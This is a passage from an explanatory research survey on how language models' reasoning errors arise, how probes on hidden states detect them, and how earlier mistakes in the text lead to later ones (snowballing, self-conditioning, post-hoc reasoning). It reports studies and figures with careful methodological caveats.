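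At 8 billion parameters, about 53% of the wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% had a fatal step and 9% were near misses. The main probe, a small transformer, read the hidden states of each step in turn and learned to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger using eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or backtracked.

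The difference was too consistent to be chance but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contain some information that those features lack. Still, fairly crude features of the text are enough to match most of the probe's success.

The errors the probe missed are more revealing. Subhnil and colleagues counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

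| Kind of wrong trace | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The overall level of these figures means little because only 17% of the larger model's traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will seldom put the chance of a right answer below 50%. The differences between the rows matter more. A probe that recognised specific mistakes should do well on traces with a fatal step, and one that recognised hopeless problems should do well on capability gaps. This probe failed to flag both types far more often than it failed to flag near misses. After controlling for trace length, difficulty and two other variables, traces with a fatal step were still 12.5 percentage points more likely than near misses to go undetected in the larger model, but only 3.7 points more likely in the smaller one.

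One possible explanation is that the probe measures how settled the model is. After a sign error, a model may develop the wrong branch as steadily as it would a right one, whereas in a near miss the outcome is open until the end. The experiment did not test this, but it did show that the ranking of traces depends on the probe. Another probe, trained on the same hidden states with rollout results as labels for the wrong traces, gave near misses better scores than traces with a fatal step. The two probes also differed in other parts of their design, so the new labels may not fully explain the reversal. Either way, the hidden states do not contain a single "error signal" that determines what every probe will find.

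In the larger model, the main probe's estimated chance of a right answer was only half a percentage point lower at the fatal step itself than at other steps in a similar position in the trace. In the smaller model, there was no detectable difference.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe specifically to find the fatal step. They compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L, and predicts step f · (L − 1), rounded, where f is a fraction chosen on other traces. This rule can work because fatal steps usually come late, around 70% to 75% of the way through. In the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal step in 46.9% of traces, and the probe in 46.3%. The probe was less accurate than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five probes was 2.6 points more accurate than the rule under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the only probe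 tested on this task was trained on rollout results and reached at most 43%, against 50% for the rule.

These results don't rule out a signal at the fatal step. Because of an alignment error, the hidden states often came from somewhat earlier in the text than intended, and for about half the traces the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, since 8 rollouts give only a rough estimate of V(t).

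A fatal step is also different from a false statement, because a model can recover from a false sum or take a valid step into a dead end. Probes trained on human labels of individual steps did better in some of Alvarez and Baheri's tests. The results show that a probe can predict failure well without detecting the step that caused it.

### When the model recalls something false

On factual questions, an error signal may reflect whether the model has recalled anything. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect recall and not truth. A model that has stored little about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with a guess such as "Portland". It may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because its training text often mentions the two together. That answer is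 also wrong (he was born in Honolulu), but the model produces it by much the same process as when it correctly says that Obama taught in Chicago.

Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the person's name to the rest of the prompt and measuring how much the predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if blocking the name changed the predictions more than it did on average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors on 12,293 prompts.

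| Method (Llama-3-8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The sorting method explains part of this contrast, because it selects associated errors for their strong dependence on the name, which right answers share. Cheang and colleagues therefore also corrupted the hidden states for the name and for the last token, and again found that associated errors behaved like right answers. Consistent with this, a model learned to refuse 82% of unassociated questions when trained on that kind, but only 33% of associated ones when trained on those. However, 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states do contain some information about associated errors.

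The experiments used single facts, not chains of reasoning. A sum such as 48 + 37 is not a fact of this kind, and Sun and colleagues' probes could recover the correct digits when the model got them wrong. But written reasoning often relies on remembered facts and formulas. If a model confidently recalls the wrong formula, there may be little internal sign of the error, and the model's failure to flag it needs no special explanation.

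A signal can also come from the answer alone. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models on four sets of factual questions. They then blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question. For some answers, the probe's classification changed, and they call these signals question-anchored. For others, the probe's output barely changed, and they call these signals answer-anchored. When they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the answer-anchored signals again hardly changed.

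In another test, they took questions the model had answered correctly and swapped in the subject of a different question. "Columbia" is right for the capital of South Carolina but wrong for most other states. A signal that compares the answer with the question should change after such a swap. Question-anchored signals flipped much more often than answer-anchored ones. An answer-anchored signal may still detect that a statement sounds doubtful or contradicts itself, but it can't be checking whether the answer fits the question.

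The question-anchored kind was more common for well-known subjects, on which the models were also more accurate, and the answer-anchored kind was more common for obscure ones. So the signal most resembles a check when the model has relevant knowledge, which is also when it helps least with errors caused by ignorance.

Luo and colleagues also found that another probe could identify which kind of signal was present from the hidden states, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93. They call this self-awareness, but they measured only whether a probe can separate the two cases, not whether the model itself uses the distinction. In general, detecting an error signal with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

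### From information that a probe can read to information the model uses

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model turns the vector h at the last layer into scores by multiplying it by a fixed table of numbers U. Suppose v is a direction for which U · v = 0. Then

U · (h + αv) = U · h

for any strength α. The amount of v in the hidden state could perfectly indicate whether the last step was wrong, and a probe would find it, but changing it would leave every score the same. In earlier layers, information can go unused in a similar way if no later layer responds to it. It may be a by-product of another computation, or serve a purpose unrelated to correcting the text.

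Some controls test whether the probe has found the right property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a method by Hewitt and Liang in which researchers give words arbitrary labels and train a second probe to predict them. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's success is better evidence of its ability to learn than of what the hidden states contain.

Researchers can also control for simpler features. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that a probe on Qwen3-14B could tell three types of reasoning apart with 100% accuracy, but the examples of each type came from a different benchmark. Accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length. A comparable study of error probes would control for question difficulty and trace length, compare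 the probe with a strong classifier on the same text, and test it on pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to remove it or change it. In amnesic probing, they remove from the hidden state whatever the probe was reading. For a probe with a weight vector w of length 1, this means computing

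h̃ = h − (w · h) w

and letting the model continue from h̃. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers usually train a new probe on what remains and repeat the subtraction until no linear probe does better than chance. If the model's behaviour changes, and removing random directions of the same kind does not change it as much, then the model was probably using the information.

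Activation patching complements removal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that patching can test whether the information the probe identified is enough to produce the behaviour.

In the chair example, a researcher could let the model write "75" and then remove the error signal from the hidden states that follow. If the model then adds "wait, that should be 85" less often than it normally does, the signal contributes to correction. If the rate stays the same, the model may not be using the signal, or a copy may survive at another token or in a form that the probe can't read. A researcher could also patch the signal into runs where the sum is right. If the model then questions those sums, the signal is enough to trigger a check.

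Such tests can separate signals that look alike to a probe. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a small network that solves mazes while updating two internal states. Probes could read the overall path from both. But when the researchers copied each state separately from a different run, one transferred the partly worked-out path more strongly than the other.

Steering can also work where decoding fails. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study by Nadaf in which adding certain vectors to the hidden states steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, although three decoding methods had failed to find the answer there. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information or doesn't use it.

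Steering experiments also need controls, because pushing hidden states in almost any direction can change the text. Sahoo and colleagues compared the effect of their probe's direction on reasoning type with that of 20 random directions and found no significant difference. Yuan and colleagues conclude from their steering tests that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal. A failed steering test is only limited evidence that a signal has no causal role, since the direction that best predicts an error may not be the one that affects later layers.

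### What it takes for a model to know that a step is wrong

Philosophers have proposed stricter standards than a high AUROC. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief. It should be accurate, at least on matters the model has information about. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents a claim as true does not also represent its negation as true. It should be uniform, working in much the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output. Each condition is a matter of degree.

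Error signals meet some conditions of this standard better than others. They can be accurate in simple arithmetic but are less accurate elsewhere. They also transfer poorly from mathematics to science or logic, which counts against uniformity. The experiments on error probes described so far have not tested coherence, which would require, for example, that "48 + 37 is not 75" get a low error score whenever "48 + 37 = 75" gets a high one. Use is the hardest condition to establish and the most important here, because a signal that plays no part in producing text cannot help the model correct its reasoning.

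*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed conditions for attributing knowledge to a language model. It proposes using the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge, in which a single internal state is the common cause of a pattern of behaviour. It describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin, and the model's answers changed for related wordings as well as for the original sentence. None of the error-probe results above involved a comparable edit. Gekhman and colleagues' definition is more permissive, since a model can meet it without using the answer that a probe ranks first.

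A researcher with a well-controlled probe may therefore say that, after the model writes "75", its hidden states contain information that the sum is wrong. To say that the model knew this as it went on to multiply, in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, the researcher would also have to show that the signal concerned this sum rather than the difficulty of the question, and that changing the signal changes what the model writes next. Sun and colleagues' results on addition come close to meeting the first requirement, because the probes recover particular digits. It is still unclear whether the model uses those digits to check its answer.

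## How earlier mistakes in the text produce later ones

Once a model has written "48 + 37 = 75", any internal signal that the sum is wrong competes with the written answer. Consistency pressure is the pull on each new token to fit the text already written, whether or not that text is correct. Next-token prediction is enough to produce this pull. In most writing, "75 × 6 =" is followed by 450, so a model trained to predict text tends to write 450 even when the 75 was a mistake.

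A mistake can affect later text in two ways. The model may carry it forward, for example by correctly multiplying a wrong total. It may also make new mistakes that don't follow from the first, because text with one error is more likely to contain others. Experiments differ in which effect they measure, so their results can look contradictory to a reader who confuses the two.

### Predicting the next step of a careless writer

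Suppose a reader has to predict whether the next step in a text will be wrong. The reader knows that 95% of such texts come from careful writers, who get 1% of their steps wrong, and 5% from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. Before seeing any steps, the reader should expect an error rate of

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245

or about 2.5%. If the first step turns out to be wrong, the probability that the writer is careless rises, by Bayes' rule, to

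(0.05 × 0.30) / 0.0245 ≈ 0.61

and the predicted error rate for the next step rises to 0.61 × 0.30 + 0.39 × 0.01, or about 19%.

| Steps seen so far | Chance that the writer is careless | Predicted chance that the next step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% |
| One wrong | 61% | 19% |
| Two wrong | 98% | 29% |
| One wrong, then ten right | 5% | 2.4% |

The reader's forecasts are correct, given the text. But a language model writes by sampling from its forecasts, so a model that predicted this way would make errors nearly eight times as often after a single mistake. The figures are invented for illustration and don't describe a mechanism anyone has measured inside a model.

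In the example, the reader revises the forecast only after noticing that the step was wrong. If a model worked this way, an internal signal that a step was wrong could make another error more likely instead of prompting a correction.

### Answers that come before their justification

Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea of hallucination snowballing in 2023 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, and none did. To defend a wrong answer, a model would therefore have to make a specific false claim, such as that the number had certain factors, that a particular senator met both conditions,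 or that an unlisted flight existed.

GPT-4 began 95.7% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT 98.4%, so the models usually answered before writing out any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that one step of computation isn't enough for such questions. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but finding a route may require following many links one after another. They cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer of limited numerical precision can't solve route-finding problems of this kind in a single step. A similar limit applies to testing primes. The theorem applies only above a certain problem size, so it doesn't prove that twelve flights are too many.

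The first word of an answer is therefore often a guess, and the justification then has to fit it. GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 as 13 × 745, described earlier, is one example. GPT-4 also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In a new session, it said he had attended Bowdoin.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it rejected separately | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it rejected separately |
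|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

ChatGPT's average of 67% hides a large difference between tasks. It accepted most of its false factorisations when asked about them separately, so for primes the simplest explanation of its later errors is that it couldn't tell they were wrong. (For the senators, the published counts for ChatGPT are 98 out of 153, which is 64% and not 68.6%.)

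Every claim in this check was false, so a model that tended to say "no" would score well even if it recognised none of its errors. That tendency could have inflated GPT-4's score on the prime-number questions, where its wrong answers were also "no". It can't explain GPT-4's score on the flight questions, where the model wrongly said "yes" to 88% of the original questions and then said "no" to 94% of its own false claims.

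When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the question, the average error rate fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 rejected about 95% of the false claims in its remaining wrong answers when it saw them separately. In one wrong answer, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and in the next step it took the flight that didn't exist. This example is closer to the chair bill than the prime number example is, because the first mistake occurs in the reasoning and not in a hasty answer.

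Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the model made the later false claims to stay consistent with its first word, but they never changed that word to see whether the claims changed with it.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) compared conversations that differed by one token, the "Yes" or "No" written in the model's turn in reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" Armstrong then measured how likely the model was to say yes to another question about the same topic. The average change in the probability of "yes" was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of 22 open models, and 71 points in the remaining one, the smallest Qwen3 model.

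Armstrong then subtracted the hidden states for "No" from those for "Yes" and averaged the differences over many questions to get a single direction. Removing this direction from a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. This causal evidence, which most error probes lack, shows that models carry their own written answers forward in the residual stream and that later layers use them.

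An earlier answer often pushes the next one in the opposite direction. In the three models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), a "yes" to the first question made a "yes" to the second more likely in 63% to 93% of pairs, compared with only about half in their tuned versions. Some of the opposite shifts make sense, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But in one tuned model, changing the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) raised the share of pairs that shifted in the same direction from 12% to 81%, which logic can't explain. Armstrong's questions ask for opinions, so the experiment shows that an earlier answer influences the next one, but not that an earlier error produces a new error.

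### Self-conditioning in a running sum

A model can fail at long tasks without any consistency pressure. If each step is right with probability p, regardless of what came before, the chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that chance falls to about one half after 69 steps. To show that errors cause more errors, an experimenter has to demonstrate that the error rate at each step rises when the earlier text contains mistakes.

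*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, which has 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

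The scoring checks each turn against the model's own previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward does not lower later scores. Suppose "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, and the model gives 98 as the total after "alarm". If it then gives 67 after "coach", the second turn counts as correct because 98 − 31 is 67, even though the true total is 57.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the whole history was correct, so the length of the text alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors.

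Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but all three got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model uses its own past replies to predict what comes next, much as it uses worked examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, including patterns of errors.

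That explanation resembles the example of the careless writer, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A history full of wrong totals also makes it unclear which number the model should build on. If the scoring rule is applied literally, a model that noticed the problem and went back to the true total would be marked wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also read failed attempts by AI agents on three benchmarks of web and household tasks, using another group's annotations. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for instance because the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. They caution that deciding whether a given step in such tasks is wrong requires judgement.

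### A wrong count that continues

A follow-up in October 2026 shows a model carrying a mistake forward without making new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and number each line, with long reasoning switched off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 lines. When Serval raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10 after about 100 lines, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 lines later in all 20 runs.

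These later lines would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, since each number is one more than the last. The task also required the model to carry the count forward, so the model was arguably following instructions. Still, the jump between two neighbouring lines was visible in the text, and the model never went back to correct it. When Serval added a line with the correct count before every new record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

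In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before every record, and the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. It never went wrong when an accurate reminder of the count also appeared before each record. Filler text of the same length did not give this protection. A single reminder just after the first error was less effective than repeated reminders. Of the 15 runs that had gone wrong, 5 never returned to the right count, and 4 others recovered but later went wrong again. In the five that never recovered, the model kept counting from its own wrong number, even though the correct count appeared immediately before the new record.

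Earlier errors can't explain every late one. Serval's model also had to spot records it had already seen. Its error rate on this part of the task rose from about 0.1% before line 200 to more than 1% afterwards, even in stretches where it had made no earlier mistake of any kind. This comparison rests on only ten errors after line 200, across two machines.

### Whether long reasoning removes the effect

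Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking mode, in which Qwen3 models write long reasoning before each reply. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from producing likely continuations of the text towards producing correct answers. Or the models may have ignored the wrong totals. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier answers, which suggests that they worked out the sum afresh.

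Other results in the same work suggest that the models ignored the wrong totals. Gemma 3 models that wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning still showed self-conditioning. Their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, whereas thinking mode discards it after each turn. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a Gemma model considerably. Telling the models to re-check the total before each reply helped Gemma models in early turns but used up their context sooner. It made almost no difference to the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which sometimes made mistakes while checking.

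A model keeping a running sum can start again from the list of words, but reasoning models do worse when they have to engage with the faulty text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions with each problem and told them to check these drafts before writing their own. Across eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, performance typically dropped by 10% to 20%. On a difficult subset of one mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score from 91% to 85% and that of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 59% to 21%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%.

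Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the attempts in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much of their usual accuracy on those attempts and sometimes exceeded it, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. On the same competition, it solved 34% of the problems after rejecting the draft, compared with 59% when there was no draft. The comparison is rough because the attempts in which it rejected the draft may cover a different mix of problems.

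The new solutions also resembled the drafts. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, so one can draw each solution as a tree and measure how different two solutions are by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions that were closer to it than the ones they wrote from scratch. This was generally true even when the model had correctly rejected the draft.

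This is among the most direct evidence on why models continue with errors they can detect. The model writes that the draft is wrong, which is more explicit than an internal signal read by a probe, yet the draft still influences it. However, most of the drafts came from other models and were in the prompt, where models tend to correct mistakes more readily than in their own turn. GPT-OSS-20B also got steadily worse when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, while taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved its accuracy.

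A model can still reach the right answer after a mistake in its reasoning, despite the pressure to stay consistent with it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment on problems that a model had already solved correctly. The researchers changed one step of the written reasoning to make it wrong, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, openly corrected it in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the remaining 45.3%. These shares depend on the rules used to classify the continuations, and a simpler set of rules put the share of wrong answers at 43%.

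The rate of open correction is much higher than the 6% or less in the work on DeepSeek-R1 models described earlier, so it clearly depends on the model and test conditions. Being good at a problem may not protect a model much from its earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved each problem with and without errors in their own earlier turns. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between these two rates was 0.30 after two wrong turns and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.73 after two wrong turns, so that model's success without errors was a much better predictor of its success with them.

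### Runs of false claims in long factual answers

The studies so far mostly insert errors into the text by hand. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) instead looks at natural errors in long factual answers, such as biographies. A version of Claude with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then measured how often an unsupported claim followed a supported one and how often it followed another unsupported one. Because some topics are harder for a model than others, the table uses only answers that contained both kinds of claim.

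| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

As models get larger, the chance that a false claim is followed by another falls from 80% to 50%. The chance of a false claim after a true one falls proportionally more, so the relative risk, which is the first rate divided by the second, rises. Chakrabarti concludes from this rise that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, but the difference between the two rates grows only between the two smallest models, from 6 percentage points to about 20, and then stays there.

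The table also doesn't show that the first false claim caused the second. A model may be accurate about a person's career but not their childhood, in which case false claims about the childhood will come in a row. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists three possible reasons why long answers become less accurate: earlier errors may lead to later ones, a long context may be harder to handle, or the model may state its most reliable facts first and then run out of them. Only the first is snowballing, but the last would also produce runs of false claims near the end of an answer, and Chakrabarti does find that claims become less accurate as an answer goes on.

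### Bias, risk and the contraction experiment

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compares the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. For a possible next token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log s(x)

where p is the model's probability and s the stronger model's. The square of δ, averaged over the tokens the model might choose, splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

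Chakrabarti calls the average disagreement, E[δ], "bias" and the variance of the disagreement, Var[δ], "risk". Risk is high when the model heavily overrates some candidates but not others, so the disagreement depends heavily on which candidate it picks.

Suppose the weaker model gives two birthplaces a probability of 0.5 each, while the stronger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms, δ is −0.59 for the first and 1.61 for the second, so the bias is 0.51 and the risk is 1.21. If the stronger model had also given each place 0.5, the bias and the risk would both be zero, but the weaker model's uncertainty would be the same. This is why Chakrabarti argues that a model's own uncertainty cannot reveal the risk. As the Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, bias and risk both shrank, but risk rose from 31% to 49% of the total.

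At the first unsupported claim in an answer, the model's uncertainty, the bias and the risk all jumped. Uncertainty lost half of its increase within one token, while the risk (measured as a standard deviation) took three to five tokens to do so. Chakrabarti describes the text that follows as confident but precarious. This difference lasted only for those first few tokens. Once both measures levelled off, uncertainty was proportionally at least as far above its starting level as the risk was.

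Chakrabarti tested whether the risk causes later errors by reducing it while the model was writing. When the stronger model was confident about a token that the weaker one badly underrated, the experiment replaced the weaker model's probabilities for a token or two with

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the original average disagreement. The squared term takes probability away from every token whose disagreement is far from the average, in either direction. The number λ controls how much the variance shrinks, and ν keeps the average at μ. Because the method penalises unusually underrated tokens as well as overrated ones, it doesn't simply copy the stronger model's answer.

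This contraction reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. For Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 22% to 9%. Increasing the variance had no such benefit in the four models that allowed the comparison, which supports the view that the variance matters.

These figures are best cases because Chakrabarti chose the most successful setting for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen3 and OLMo tests also started from only about 20 answers per model. The contraction needs the stronger model to run at every step, to decide when to intervene and to calculate δ, so a model working alone could not do it. The task was factual writing with long reasoning switched off, so the result may not apply to chains of reasoning, which Chakrabarti leaves outside the scope of the work.

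A second version of the experiment applied the contraction only between two consecutive false claims, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Chakrabarti selected passages in which the second claim was false, so almost any change to the text would have replaced some of those claims with true ones. In Qwen3-8B, half of the claims that follow a false claim are true anyway, and the contraction prevented 33% to 39%. Without a comparison in which the model writes the passage again without the contraction, one can't tell how much the contraction added.

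### Whether the model could recognise the later errors

Zhang and colleagues found that, when asked, models can often reject the false claims that their earlier mistakes led them to make. Chakrabarti calls the failure behind such claims "invisible to the model itself". The two conclusions conflict only if a model has a single way of detecting errors.

Chakrabarti's evidence comes from the probabilities a model gives to its next tokens and from how much its sampled answers disagree. One test used semantic entropy, a detector that samples many answers to the same prompt and measures how much they differ in meaning. In four Qwen3 models, the score was 28% to 34% lower for later false claims in a run than for the first one, which makes the later claims harder, but not impossible, to detect.

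The algebra shows that one can't calculate the risk from p alone. The hidden states, which Chakrabarti did not probe, could still contain other signs of the error, as they did in Gekhman and colleagues' work.

Zhang and colleagues' test has the opposite gap, because a model's rejection of a claim in a new session doesn't show that any sign of the error was present when the model wrote it. After "No, 9677 is not prime", a factorisation usually comes next, so the model may write a false one with little uncertainty and still reject it when asked later. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model.

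The tasks also differ in what a model can check. It can test a factor with a short calculation and look up a flight in the prompt, but it can't work out a stranger's birthplace. Chakrabarti did not ask the models about their false claims in a new session, so we don't know how many they would have rejected. Asking them, and probing the hidden states between successive false claims, would show whether the models lack the information or have it but don't use it.

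In the chair bill example, the model's uncertainty can be low after the mistake even though the bill is wrong. Once "75" is in the text, 450 is the correct product of 75 and 6, so a monitor that uses only token probabilities would have no basis for flagging it.

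## When the answer is chosen before the reasoning is written

So far, the false sum in the chair bill has led to the wrong total, but the order could be reversed. The model's hidden states might already favour 450 dollars by the time it has read the question. The model would then write "48 + 37 = 75" because that sum leads to 450 dollars, so the answer would cause the mistake. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning, or rationalisation.

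When a model chooses its answer before writing any reasoning, the commitment exists only in its hidden states. Consistency pressure instead comes from text already written, such as GPT-4's opening "No" in the snowballing experiments. The two can reinforce each other, because every step the model writes to support a hidden answer becomes text that later steps have to fit.

To show that a model chooses its answer before writing its reasoning, researchers need evidence that the answer is present early and that it affects what the model writes. That evidence would still not establish whether the model represents the supporting steps as false.

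### Reading the answer at the end of the question

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to spot anachronisms and judge whether behaviour is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the hidden state at the final colon.

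The probe takes the average hidden state for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracts the average for "no":

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe scores a new question by the cosine similarity between the question's hidden state and w. Cox and colleagues randomly varied whether "yes" was option A or option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

In the table, the accuracy gain is an average over the five models, and the other columns give the range across them.

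| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | none | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 9 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 10 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues argue that the probe predicts answers best on tasks where reasoning improves accuracy least. The first two tasks and logical deduction fit that pattern, but the sport task fits it less well. Reasoning raised accuracy on the sport task about as much as on logical deduction, yet the probe could still predict most answers in advance. A model can apparently form an answer early and still benefit from reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning changes that answer only on some questions.

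The last two columns come from 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. In one test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. Few answers changed, even in logical deduction, where the probe did worst. So even if a model can answer without its written reasoning, it may not have settled on an answer at the colon, since it can compute one while processing the tokens that follow.

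The other test showed that models often follow the written reasoning when it conflicts with their hidden answer. Each model was given its own reasoning, with small edits that made it imply the opposite answer. On anachronisms, this changed more than half of every model's answers, although the probe had decoded the original answers almost perfectly.

### What a model writes to support a steered answer

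To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and tried to push it towards the wrong answer by adding w to the hidden states at every token after the prompt. As a control, they added random vectors of the same size, perpendicular to w. If a push reduced the model to guessing, about half of its yes-or-no answers would change.

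Steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less. In one example, the unsteered model stated a true premise about Lionel Messi and correctly rejected a sentence about him. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort a random sample of 200 steered reasoning traces by whether the premises were true and whether the answer followed from them.

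| Kind of reasoning | Premises | Answer follows? | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | Told that Mel finished above Ada, the model infers that Ada finished above Mel, so Ada could have won | 47 |
| Non-entailment | All true | No | The model writes that limes are the cheapest fruit, then calls that very statement implausible | 40 |
| Hallucination | At least one false | No | The model misdescribes clues about three birds, then rejects a true statement about their order | 108 |
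| Sound | All true | Yes | None should exist, because every steered answer was wrong | 5 |

GPT-5-mini gave the same label in 81.5% of cases when it judged the sample again. Over half of the traces were hallucinations, which became more common as the steering got stronger, so each label's share partly depends on the steering strength the researchers chose.

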